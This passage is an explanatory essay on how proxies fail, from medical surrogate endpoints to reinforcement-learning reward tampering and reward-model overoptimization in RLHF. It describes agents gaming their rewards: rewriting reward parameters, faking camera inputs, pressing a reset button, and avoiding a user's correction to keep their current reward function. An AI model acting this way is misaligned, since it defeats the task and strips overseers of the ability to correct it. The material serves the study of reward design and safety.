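where T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and W and both noises have mean 0 and variance 1. Treatment raises S by 1, which adds 1 to Y. But it also lowers Y by 2 directly, so patients end up 1 point worse off. The harmful direct effect outweighs the benefit through the surrogate.

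Prentice's criterion still holds. If a treated and an untreated patient have the same S, the drug contributed 1 to the treated patient's S, so W and the noise together contributed 1 less than in the untreated patient. On average, half of that difference comes from W. The treated patient is therefore half a point less ill on average, which accounts for 2 points of Y and exactly offsets the drug's direct harm.

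The criterion is still useful here if one reads the data correctly. Average Y equals −S in both groups because sicker patients have a higher S. Someone who relied on this association would correctly predict that raising S by 1 lowers Y by 1. Knowing that S is a real cause of good health could lead someone to expect, wrongly, that the drug will help.

### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, treatment raises the surrogate on average and the surrogate raises the outcome on average, yet treatment lowers the outcome on average. The harmful second path described earlier can cause this, and torcetrapib's effect on LDL is close to a real example. But the paradox can also occur when the treatment's whole effect goes through the surrogate.

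Suppose that there are two equally common kinds of patient, who respond differently both to the drug and to a change in S.

| | Effect of treatment on S | Effect of one unit of S on Y | Effect of treatment on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of patients | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| Second half of patients | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| Average | +0.5 | +1 | −2.5 |

Multiplying the two averages would predict that treatment raises Y by 0.5. In fact it harms every single patient. The first half get more of something that is bad for them, and the second half get less of something they need. In general, when there is no direct effect and each effect is linear,

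average effect of T on Y = (average effect of T on S) × (average effect of S on Y) + covariance of the two effects.

Here the covariance is −3, because the drug raises S in exactly the patients who are better off without it. If either effect were the same for everyone, the covariance would be zero and the simple multiplication would be right.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, describe a hypothetical heart drug, using an example first constructed by Chen, Geng and Jia. The surrogate is whether extra heartbeats stop, and the outcome is survival. For 70% of patients, the drug raises the chance of stopping the extra beats from 2% to 99%, but stopping them raises survival only from 98% to 99%. For the other 30%, stopping the extra beats raises survival from 0% to 98%, but the drug lowers the chance of stopping them from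 98% to 79%. On average, the drug raises the chance of stopping the extra beats by 62 percentage points, and stopping them raises survival by 30 points, but the drug lowers survival by 5 points.

These figures are invented, and this is unlikely to be what went wrong in CAST. Doctors there had checked beforehand that the drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, so the trial should have contained few patients of the second kind. A direct effect of the drugs is a more likely explanation.

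### Ruling the paradox out

Several sets of conditions guarantee that a treatment which improves the surrogate does not harm patients on average. One set, which builds on a 2011 criterion that Ma and colleagues describe, has three parts:

1. Treatment shifts the surrogate upwards as a whole. Whatever threshold one picks, treated patients are at least as likely to exceed it.
2. Among untreated patients, those with a higher S do at least as well on average as those with a lower S.
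3. At every value of S, treated patients do at least as well on average as untreated ones.

These conditions are enough because we can turn the untreated group into the treated group in two steps, neither of which can lower average Y. The first step gives the untreated group the treated group's values of S but keeps the untreated relationship between S and Y. Average Y can't fall in this step because of the first two conditions. The second step switches to the treated group's relationship between S and Y, and average Y can't fall because of the third condition.

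Each of the earlier failures violates one of the conditions. In Ma and colleagues' example, Y falls as S rises, which violates the second. The invented heart trial violates the third. Among patients whose extra beats continue, 97% survive without the drug but only about 10% survive with it, because nearly all the patients in this group who take the drug are people who needed the beats to stop.

However, checking the third condition requires outcomes for patients on the drug, and doctors use a surrogate to avoid waiting for those outcomes. A version by Tyler VanderWeele is even harder to check because it depends on hidden factors, which by definition nobody has measured. It requires that, at every level of those factors, neither the treatment nor the surrogate does harm on average, and the treatment doesn't make a high surrogate value less likely.

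Yin and colleagues found a condition that needs less. It assumes that the treatment has no direct effect and that S and Y are both yes-or-no variables. Researchers need outcomes only for untreated patients, plus an estimate of the average effect of S on Y. It is not enough for this effect to be positive. It must exceed a threshold, and one sufficient threshold is

(share of treated patients with a bad S) + (share of untreated patients with both a good S and a good Y).

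In the invented heart trial, this threshold is 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37, and the alternative threshold that Yin and colleagues give is higher. The surrogate's effect on survival is 0.30, so the data can't exclude the paradox. The condition is close to the best possible, because whenever the effect falls short of both thresholds, some population with the paradox would produce the same data. To use it, researchers still have to estimate how much the surrogate affects the outcome, which may be no easier than measuring the outcome itself.

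A treatment may harm some patients even when the paradox is absent on average. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, and a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome. The treatment raises the share of good outcomes by 3 percentage points, but 23.5% of people are worse off than they would be without it. They cite warfarin, which prevents strokes but causes fatal bleeding in some patients. Nobody can be harmed in this way if the treatment affects the outcome only through a yes-or-no surrogate.

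Recent work has focused on moving from an old study to a new one. Hsiao and colleagues point out that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a failed check does not mean that the paradox is present. A successful check is also limited, because researchers can make it only in the earlier study, where they measured Y, and must then assume that the relationship between S and Y is the same in the new study.

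They instead ask how far that relationship would have to change before the new treatment became harmful. They take the curves relating S to Y in the earlier study, generate many others that differ from them by a limited amount, and apply each to the surrogate values from the new study. The surrogate result is fragile if even small changes to the curves often produce a negative effect on Y, and more trustworthy if only very large changes do. The answer depends on which curves they allow, and a drug with an unfamiliar side effect could change the relationship more than any of those curves do.

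Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, address a different gap. No trial can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, so the data never show how one person's results under the two conditions are related. Liu and colleagues choose the way of using the surrogate that performs best in the worst case they allow. When the data can't rule out that the surrogate is misleading, their method gives it little or no weight. It may therefore also discard useful information from a good surrogate. Where many past trials exist, researchers can also compare the effects on S and Y across trials.

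### Where the comparison with a reward breaks down

A drug acts in the same way whether or not anyone measures the surrogate. Flecainide's harmful effects, for example, were not a means of lowering the count of extra beats. Training a system on a reward is different because it reinforces whatever raises the reward, including methods unavailable to a drug. An agent rewarded for a low count of extra beats could unplug the monitor if it had access to the equipment.

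Drug companies test many compounds and take forward those that do well on a surrogate, so they may favour one that improves the surrogate without helping patients. But they choose from a limited set, and each compound stays the same during testing, so the medical failures happened under fairly light optimization pressure. These failures show that a proxy can fail without anyone gaming it, and proxies would probably fail more often under a determined search.

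Medicine also has a safeguard that reward-based training often lacks. In CAST and ILLUMINATE, people monitored deaths and could stop the trial. If the researchers had recorded only heart rhythm and cholesterol, both trials would have looked successful.

The conditions that rule out the paradox are also harder to apply to training. A drug stays the same after it passes an outcome trial, but each round of training produces the equivalent of a new treatment, so evidence about how reward and goal moved together under the previous one may no longer apply.

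## What do causal diagrams of reward tampering show?

To work out when an agent has a reason to tamper with its own reward, researchers add the agent's choices to the causal graph.

### Adding decisions and rewards to the graph

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, define a causal influence diagram as a causal graph with three kinds of node:

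- Decision nodes are the agent's choices.
- Utility nodes are the quantities the agent tries to maximize. In reinforcement learning, these are the rewards.
- Chance nodes are everything else.

An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

In their example, software recommends how many calories a person should eat, with the aim of making that person as fit as possible. The right amount depends on physical activity, which the software can't observe, so it uses the step count from a fitness tracker:

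activity → step count → recommended calories → fitness

Activity also affects fitness directly. Looking at the step count is useful to the software because the count carries information about activity. The software has no reason to change the count, because its recommendation comes too late to affect it.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves the general rule that an agent can have a reason to influence a variable X only if X lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility. The paper calls such a reason an instrumental control incentive. The definition supposes that the agent could choose how its decision affects X separately from the decision's other effects. The incentive exists if that choice would change the agent's expected utility, whichever optimal policy it follows. There is no incentive if no path runs from the decision to X, because the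 choice then leaves X unchanged, or if no path runs from X to the utility, because changing X then leaves the utility unchanged.

One of their examples is an algorithm that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. Posts affect clicks directly, and also by changing the user's opinions:

posts → opinions → clicks

The user's opinions lie on a path to the reward, so changing them may increase the algorithm's reward, for instance because emotional users are easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no post can change those. The designers could instead reward the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, which removes the arrow from the changed opinions to the reward. This works only if the model accurately predicts what the user would have clicked with their original opinions. If its training data already include the effects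 of earlier posts, the algorithm can again gain reward by manipulating opinions.

A path does not prove that the incentive exists. An arrow from opinions to clicks means that opinions can affect clicks, but in a particular population they might make no difference. The other half of the theorem establishes only that, for any diagram with such a path, some set of equations would create the incentive. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't establish that one is present or which of two is stronger. Even ruling one out is only as reliable as the diagram, since one overlooked arrow can overturn the conclusion. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that the same kind of path is necessary for an agent to cause an outcome intentionally, where intention concerns the reasons for which the agent chose its policy.

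### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, apply these diagrams to a gridworld, a simple game played on a board of squares. The agent can push rocks and diamonds around, and the user wants diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area:

G = diamonds in the goal area − rocks in the goal area.

The agent's reward comes from a function with two adjustable values, a and b:

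M = a × diamonds in the goal area + b × rocks in the goal area.

The user wants a = 1 and b = −1, but the function starts by rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects both values. Two other squares switch a and b between −1 and 1 whenever the agent steps on them. The user assumes the agent will not avoid the user's square or step on these switches.

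An agent that simply maximizes its reward will set both values to 1 and then collect everything. A diamond and a rock together in the goal area are worth 0 to the user, but they now earn the agent 2. The diagram contains a path for the intended behaviour and another for the tampering:

action → positions of rocks and diamonds → reward

action → reward function → reward

**Reward function tampering** includes changing the program that computes the reward and interfering with the feedback that trains or corrects it. For example, a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets players run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. An agent may have no incentive to tamper even when there is a causal path from its actions to the reward function. If the function already gave every state the highest possible reward, the agent would gain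 nothing by changing it.

In the second version of the game, the agent can't change the function but can change what the function sees. The agent and the function share a view of only four squares near the agent. Stepping on one special square adds a fake diamond to this view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens, and trying to add a fifth clears them all. To get the most reward, the agent fills its view with four fake diamonds and walks to the goal area. The path is now

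action → how the camera shows the world → observation → reward.

Everitt and colleagues call this **input tampering**. A self-driving car would do the same if it stopped driving after finding a bug in its GPS receiver that made it appear to have arrived. In the game, tampering also has a drawback, because the agent needs the camera to navigate. If the reward function had its own camera, the agent could cover that one and still see.

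Under the rules of either game, these are just squares that lead to higher rewards. An action counts as tampering only because of what the user assumed about how the reward would be computed.

### Cutting the path through the reward function

The simplest protection is to lock or encrypt the reward process, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect this to keep working as agents become more capable. They look instead for designs in which tampering would not help the agent, however capable it is.

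One such design, which goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves, scores every imagined future with the agent's current reward function. The causal diagram then has no arrow from future versions of the function to the reward the agent is maximizing. The agent gains nothing by raising a and b later, because their current values are used to score future results.

This leaves a longer path, because the agent's later actions will follow whatever function it has by then:

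action → later reward function → later action → positions of rocks and diamonds → reward

An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its function unchanged. At the start of the game it values rocks. If it let the user correct the function, it would later collect diamonds, which is a loss under its present function. It therefore avoids both the switches and the user, and collects rocks. The design prevents one kind of tampering but encourages another, because avoiding a correction also interferes with the reward process.

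The agent can instead plan as if it would always follow its present reward function, even though it won't. This removes the arrow from the later function to the later action in the agent's own calculation, which closes the last path through the reward function. The agent then neither seeks nor avoids a change to its function. It doesn't take a detour to avoid the user, so the user corrects its reward function and it collects diamonds. This happens only if the user is on its route, because the agent has no reason to look for the user. It also has no reason to protect its function from accidental damage.

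Both versions rest on assumptions about missing arrows:

- **The function is private.** It affects the world only through what the agent does. If others could read it, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate.
- **The function scores only the state of the world.** A function that gave points for the values of future reward functions would restore the incentive directly.
- **The function carries no information about how the world works.** Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction. Only the agent that plans for future changes needs this assumption.

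**Direct learning** removes the adjustable function. The agent tries to maximize what the user really wants. It treats this as a fixed unknown and uses what the user says or does as evidence about it. No action can change the unknown, so there is no path to cut. The agent may still influence the evidence, but under similar assumptions its only reason to do so is to make the evidence more informative. In the game, it goes to the user first. A different danger is that the agent might interrogate the user by force to get information.

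Direct learning also needs a rule for how the user's behaviour reflects their wishes. The agent never observes those wishes, so it can't learn the rule from data, and the designer has to supply it. If the rule is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

A **counterfactual reward function** avoids the need for this rule. The agent maximizes the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The causal diagram has no arrow from the agent's real actions to that function. The agent must predict what the user would have done, which it can learn only if users respond the same way in the real and imagined cases. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy. Calculating the function can also take a lot of computing power.

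| Design | What the best agent of this kind does in the game |
|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it receives | Sets both values to 1, then collects diamonds and rocks |
| Uses its present function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores future changes | Leaves the switches alone, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
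| Direct learning | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | Works out that the user would have asked for diamonds, and collects them |

Designers can also combine the approaches by building an agent that learns about the user's wishes and plans for corrections, but is indifferent to changes in the learning process itself. If the learning goes wrong, the user can then switch it off without resistance.

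### Protecting the inputs

None of these designs stops an agent from taping pictures to its camera, because a fixed function rewards a fake diamond as much as a real one.

A **history-based** reward function takes the agent's entire record of actions and observations as input, so it can withhold the reward from any agent that has visited the square with the fakes. The diagram keeps all its arrows, but the agent no longer gains reward by using that path. In the game, the function could give reward only if the agent takes one step up and one to the right, and then stops. Such a function always exists if some fixed policy reliably does the task, but a designer who already knew that policy could program it directly. Using the history also doesn't protect the function from being replaced, since the original function no longer determines the reward once the agent has replaced it.

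A **belief-based** reward function, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, scores the agent's estimate of the state of the world. This removes the direct arrow from the observation to the reward. An agent that has taped a picture to its lens can work out that there are no more diamonds than before, so its reward doesn't rise. The game makes this easier because the fakes can be cleared and the agent will see the real squares again, so a model that predicts its future observations has to keep track of where the real diamonds are.

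The observation still affects the reward through the belief, so the protection depends on the belief being accurate and the reward function reading it correctly. In Everitt and colleagues' example of how this could fail, the agent's model represents 90% confidence in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1). If a later model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9), an unchanged reward function will reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for such changes may have a reason to keep its model as it is, even when a change would improve it, but an agent that ignores them does not.

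Combining belief-based rewards with the design that ignores future changes removes the incentive for both kinds of tampering, if the assumptions hold. These results are about diagrams and ideal agents. Everitt and colleagues left it to later work to turn them into practical algorithms and test them.

### A measured cause is also an effect

Neither of the tampering paths goes through the rocks and diamonds, so it makes no difference to them whether the thing the designers chose to measure is a cause or an effect of the goal. This suggests an answer to the question of causal position, although it is an inference from the diagrams and not something that Everitt and colleagues state. A program computes the reward from a reading. Even when designers reward a true cause of the goal, the optimizer may therefore be able to change the reading alone, as with the scout's record of a player's height:

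reward ← reading ← cause → goal.

Whether software has an incentive to change a reading depends on how the reading is used. In the original fitness tracker example, the step count only informs the software, so the software has no incentive to change it. Suppose the developers instead reward the software for raising the count, since walking makes people fitter. The software might persuade people to walk, or to strap the tracker to a dog. The arrows between activity, step count and fitness are the same in both designs, but in the second the count lies on a path from the software's decision to its reward.

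Causal position still matters if the reading is secure. When the only way to raise the reading is to raise the cause, the goal benefits, apart from the trade-offs that can spoil any cause proxy. A secure reading helps less with an effect proxy, because the effect can be produced without the goal. If an inspector seals the laboratory's report on a town's water, the company can still filter the sample instead of the town's supply. Tampering with the reading can undermine both kinds of proxy, but only the effect proxy is also vulnerable to changes in the effect that don't come from the goal.

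Some agents can't tamper with the reading. A chess program that can only make legal moves can't edit the code that declares the winner. But an agent acting in the real world can usually affect the equipment that measures it.

### The box and the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that even a perfect measure would not solve the problem. Cohen explains their thought experiment in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always a correct report of how good the world is. Someone points a camera at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and an agent receives that number as its reward:

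state of the world → number on the box → picture → reward

Everything the agent has seen is consistent with the reward depending on either the number on the box or the number in front of the camera. Holding a card with a 1 on it up to the lens would distinguish the two explanations, and the reward would match the number on the card. No observation can refute the camera explanation, because it correctly describes how the equipment works. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an advanced agent would have an incentive to intervene in its own reward.

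The argument concerns an idealized agent that forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from and plans to get more of it. Cohen and Hutter go much further in The Decoder, writing that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion needs additional assumptions, such as that the agent could gain control of its reward and would take drastic steps to keep it. Neither assumption follows from the ambiguity about the box.

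*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, disputes the starting point, arguing that trained agents do not, in general, pursue reward. The essay covers policy-gradient methods that use no model of the environment. These methods make an action more likely when a high reward followed it, but they don't require the trained agent to think about reward. Other critics compare the agent to a monk who knows that a drug would feel better than any meditation but declines it because he cares about other things.

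The argument by Cohen and colleagues is strongest for agents that explicitly plan to maximize predicted reward, and much weaker for agents that have only had past behaviour reinforced. If an agent never had a chance to hold up a card during training, caring about the box and caring about the camera would have earned exactly the same reward. Training would not have favoured either, and the agent's later behaviour would depend on which it happened to learn. This would be true even if, as a defender can argue, an agent facing many unfamiliar tasks has to work out what counts as success in each, and reward is its best evidence.

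The objection is less reassuring if the agent comes across the card during training, because the reward will then reinforce holding up the card, whether or not the agent knows what a reward is. In experiments, language models have also learned to alter their own rewards.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, along with their concerns about each. An agent could care only about its next reward, imitate people, or be averse to risk. It could also use quantilization, which means choosing at random from the better part of a range of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one. Or it could infer what people want from how they behave. This last idea is close to direct learning and has the same problem, because all the agent's evidence reaches it through some channel, and it can't work out from that evidence alone how far to trust the channel.

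### An action that resets the reward

Two papers from November 2026 tested what happens when an agent gains direct access to its reward signal. Both used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard training algorithm of the kind the Alignment Forum essay covers.

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents in a small gridworld where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. An agent that acts at random seldom gets that far, so the task reward alone gives it little to learn from. Metoyer therefore added a second reward, based on four "needs": to see something new, to pick something up, to drop something, and to open or close a door. Each need starts at 0.5, and the matching event lowers it. The extra reward at each step is the fall in

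drive = sum of (weight × need²).

An automated search tried 120 settings of the weights and other parameters, and Metoyer kept one that had helped agents learn two training tasks, including this one. With those weights, the drive starts at 0.64 and can't fall below zero, so the extra reward in an episode can't add up to more than 0.64.

Metoyer then trained 20 agents from scratch with this reward, and 20 more that could also press a free button to set every need to zero. Metoyer measured performance by the success rate averaged over all of training.

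| | Without the reset action | With the reset action |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate during training | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Agents that learned the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Extra reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |

The extra reward rose slightly while success at the task collapsed. Agents trained on the task reward alone had averaged 0.286, so adding the extra reward seems to have become worse than leaving it out, although those agents were trained with different random seeds. Metoyer had publicly registered a prediction of the collapse before running the test.

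In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, this is input tampering, because the button changes the needs that the reward function takes as input, not the function itself. It is also a small test of the inference about measured causes. Picking up the key and opening the door are causes of reaching the goal, and the needs are readings that normally change when those things happen. Rewarding the causes worked well until the agents could change the readings directly. The search for a reward did not protect against this because there was no reset button during the search.

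Metoyer notes that the evidence of deliberate tampering is weak. To earn the registered label "wireheading-like" (wireheading is another word for this kind of tampering), agents had to perform well below agents trained on the task alone and press the button more than once per episode. They easily met the second condition, with about 39 presses per episode towards the end of training. But their episodes were long because they kept failing, and they pressed the button on only 7.9% of steps, while an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on 14.3%. Metoyer therefore treats the fall in performance as the main evidence. The test also covered only one task, one reward and a button with no penalty for pressing it.

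An earlier paper, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), helps explain what went wrong. It used a similar, hand-designed reward with three needs and a starting drive of 0.75. On the same key-and-door task, 71 of 80 agents succeeded without the reset action and only 2 of 80 with it. On a second task, 20 of 20 succeeded without it and 0 of 20 with it.

The reward did not favour giving up on the task. An agent that fails gets no task reward and at most 0.75 from its needs. In the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent with the button could always earn at least 1.46 by pressing it once or twice and also reaching the goal. The best policy would therefore tamper and still complete the task. PPO did not find that policy, and its agents kept acting almost at random. One likely reason is that once the needs are at zero, picking up the key brings no further relief, so the extra reward stops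 guiding the agent towards the door. That would not explain why the agents did worse than those trained with no extra reward.

The diagram correctly indicates that an agent may have a reason to press the button. It says nothing about this kind of failure, because its theorems describe the best possible agent and not what a learning algorithm will find. It also leaves out the price of tampering, which Metoyer varied in the key-and-door task:

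| Cost of each press | Agents that learned the task | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

All four rows have the same arrow from the action to the needs. A tampering penalty of 0.1, about a tenth of the reward for finishing the task quickly, was enough to make the agents succeed again, though they learned more slowly than they did without the button. Metoyer had expected the tampering to continue at that penalty. This remedy works only if the designer knows which action is the tampering and can penalize it, which was easy here because Metoyer had built the button.

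### A bad reward that nobody tampers with

Suppose that an agent can't touch its reward function or its inputs. It may still find situations to which the function gives a high reward by mistake. If the function in the diamond game counted glass as diamonds, an agent could fill the goal area with broken bottles. The function would be running exactly as written, on an accurate view of the board. The path would be

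action → positions of objects → reward,

which is also the path for doing the task properly. Removing an arrow from it would remove the agent's reason to do anything useful.

Everitt and colleagues say that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function. The redesigned recommender still has this problem. Rewarding it for predicted clicks removes its incentive to change people's opinions, but it still has an incentive to show them whatever they would click on, and people often click on things they later regret. A secure reading of x doesn't help on the circle either, because x is a cause of the goal there, but pushing it too far uses up y.

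The tampering results help with one part of this problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of repeatedly updating the proxy works only if the robot doesn't interfere with the updates. An agent that scores the future with its present reward function, ignoring later changes to it, has no reason to interfere as long as that function is private and scores only the state of the world. It will pursue a bad reward function until someone replaces it, and then pursue the new one. People still have to notice that the old function was wrong, and they can't detect this from the reward, which will have been high all along.

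## What happens when a learned reward model picks up correlates of quality?

When developers can't write a formula for what they want, such as a good answer to a question, they often train a reward model to score it. In this example, the goal G is the quality of the answer, and the proxy M is the reward model's score. Good answers also tend to be longer, tidily formatted and in agreement with the user, and a reward model may learn to reward those features.

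### Learning a score from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score r. Developers assume that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point lead in reward means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible.

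Reinforcement learning then changes the policy to maximize

average score − β × (distance from the original model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the new policy gives each answer the same probability as the original model does, and it grows as those probabilities differ more.

Reward model training doesn't account for why people preferred an answer, so any feature that helps predict their choices can raise the score. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied three sets of comparisons: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and artificially generated conversations (RLCD). The longer answer was preferred in 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs, only a little more often than chance. But among answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and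 0.67. On most pairs, the models barely learned to favour either answer. When they strongly favoured one, it was usually the longer one, even when people had chosen the shorter.

### Why longer answers win

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, suggest one explanation:

length ← informativeness → quality

Being informative tends to make an answer both longer and better, so length is a common-cause proxy. A policy that pads its answers makes them longer but no better. Formatting may be the same kind of proxy, since a careful writer is more likely both to use headings and to get the facts right. Agreement with the user may be another, since users are often right and a correct answer will then agree with them.

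But length may affect the rater's choice directly, because a long answer looks thorough. In that case the reward model is predicting raters correctly, and more data of the same kind won't help. Length may also be a cause of quality, because some explanations need the space. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the best length depends on the task, since a summary should be more concise than a story.

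Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also describe what is needed to separate these effects using ordinary preference data. Every combination of features has to occur in the data. If answers on professional topics are always formal, no amount of data will show whether people like the formality or the topic. Also, no hidden factor can affect both which answers people see and which they prefer. This condition often fails because the person who writes the prompt usually also rates the answers. Medical experts, for example, ask specialized questions, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings could overestimate how much non-experts like it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore recommend targeted interventions, in which researchers deliberately vary particular features.

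It is also hard to tell how much length itself affects a finished reward model's scores. A correlation between length and score isn't enough, because long answers differ from short ones in other ways. *RATE* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite each answer with one attribute changed, and then to rewrite the result to change it back. It compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because rewriting also fixes typos, which can change the score. *RATE* suggests that the reported length bias of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. Similarly, Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found that in two reward models, a component's apparent contribution to the score did not predict how much the score changed when Nadaf replaced that component's activity.

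### A model in place of the human raters

Measuring how far a policy can safely optimize a reward model takes a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized each proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

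They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. With the gold score set to zero at the start, it followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy model and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back to its starting value 2.7 times further out.

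Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This extrapolation is modest, because d, the distance from the original policy, rises only from 2.4 to 3.2 over that range. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the original, but needed more distance to produce the same effect.

Larger proxy models and more data both gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimize more. The KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

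They attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extremal failure. Longer answers may have been better in the data, for example, but only up to a length the policy has now passed. They think the common-cause graph would produce something more like regressional failure. Quality would then fall only if the padding also did harm, perhaps by burying the useful part. But they did not examine which features their proxies had learned, so this division between the two failures is an interpretation. The design also leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want, because it defines the goal as the gold model's choices.

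Fresh feedback should help with extremal failure. If developers split the same total distance d into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts that the final gold score will be higher by βd log k. Gao and colleagues calculated this gain but did not test it. Fresh feedback leaves α unchanged, so it wouldn't remove regressional failure.

### How much of the improvement was length?

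Singhal and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on the three reward models described above. They then sorted the answers into bands of similar length and compared the rewards within each band before and after training, to measure the part of the reward gain that longer answers can't explain.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

1 − |length/target − 1|.

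A group of simulated raters, built from language models, compared the results with answers from the original model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, before and after training on the reward model | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
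| Win rate when picking the longest of 8 original answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training on length alone worked about as well as training on the learned reward. The simulated raters may prefer long answers, but training for length must also have improved something else. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight original answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time.

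Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible. Repetitive padding is very unlike the original model's writing, so it incurs a large penalty, and adding more description may reach the target with a smaller one. When they removed the penalty, the answers on WebGPT and RLCD got longer but the win rates fell to 53% and 51%. If this explanation is right, length behaved like the effect proxies discussed earlier, which improve the goal as long as they are harder to fake than to achieve genuinely.

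Attempts to remove the reward model's preference for length had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. On Stack, this lowered the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 70% to 62%, but the resulting policy wrote much shorter answers and beat the one trained on the standard reward model 57% of the time. On WebGPT, accuracy fell almost to chance. On RLCD, the correlation between length and score hardly changed. Subtracting a length penalty during training often stopped the policy from improving its reward at all.

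### Accurate reward models that fail in use

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the same problem in simulated robots, where they knew the true reward and could measure the damage. Their causal graph contains features that affect the true reward and nuisance features that don't. The two kinds may be correlated because they share a cause or because of how the data were collected. The researchers generated 52,326 preferences from the true reward and trained a reward model on them. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

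| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward scored the failed policies above the successful ones, so the failures came from the reward model rather than the policy search. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. High speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the data, so the reward model had learned a small bonus for it. The bonus had little effect at ordinary speeds, but the policy could reach speeds far higher than any in the data. Removing the nuisance features greatly improved performance on this task.

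It did not help with feeding, where the error involved a true cause of the goal. In nearly all the examples, the spoon approached the patient's face from the front. The reward model therefore learned to reward a low signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of a small distance between them, and the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. A reward model that uses only causes of the goal can still be wrong about how they affect it.

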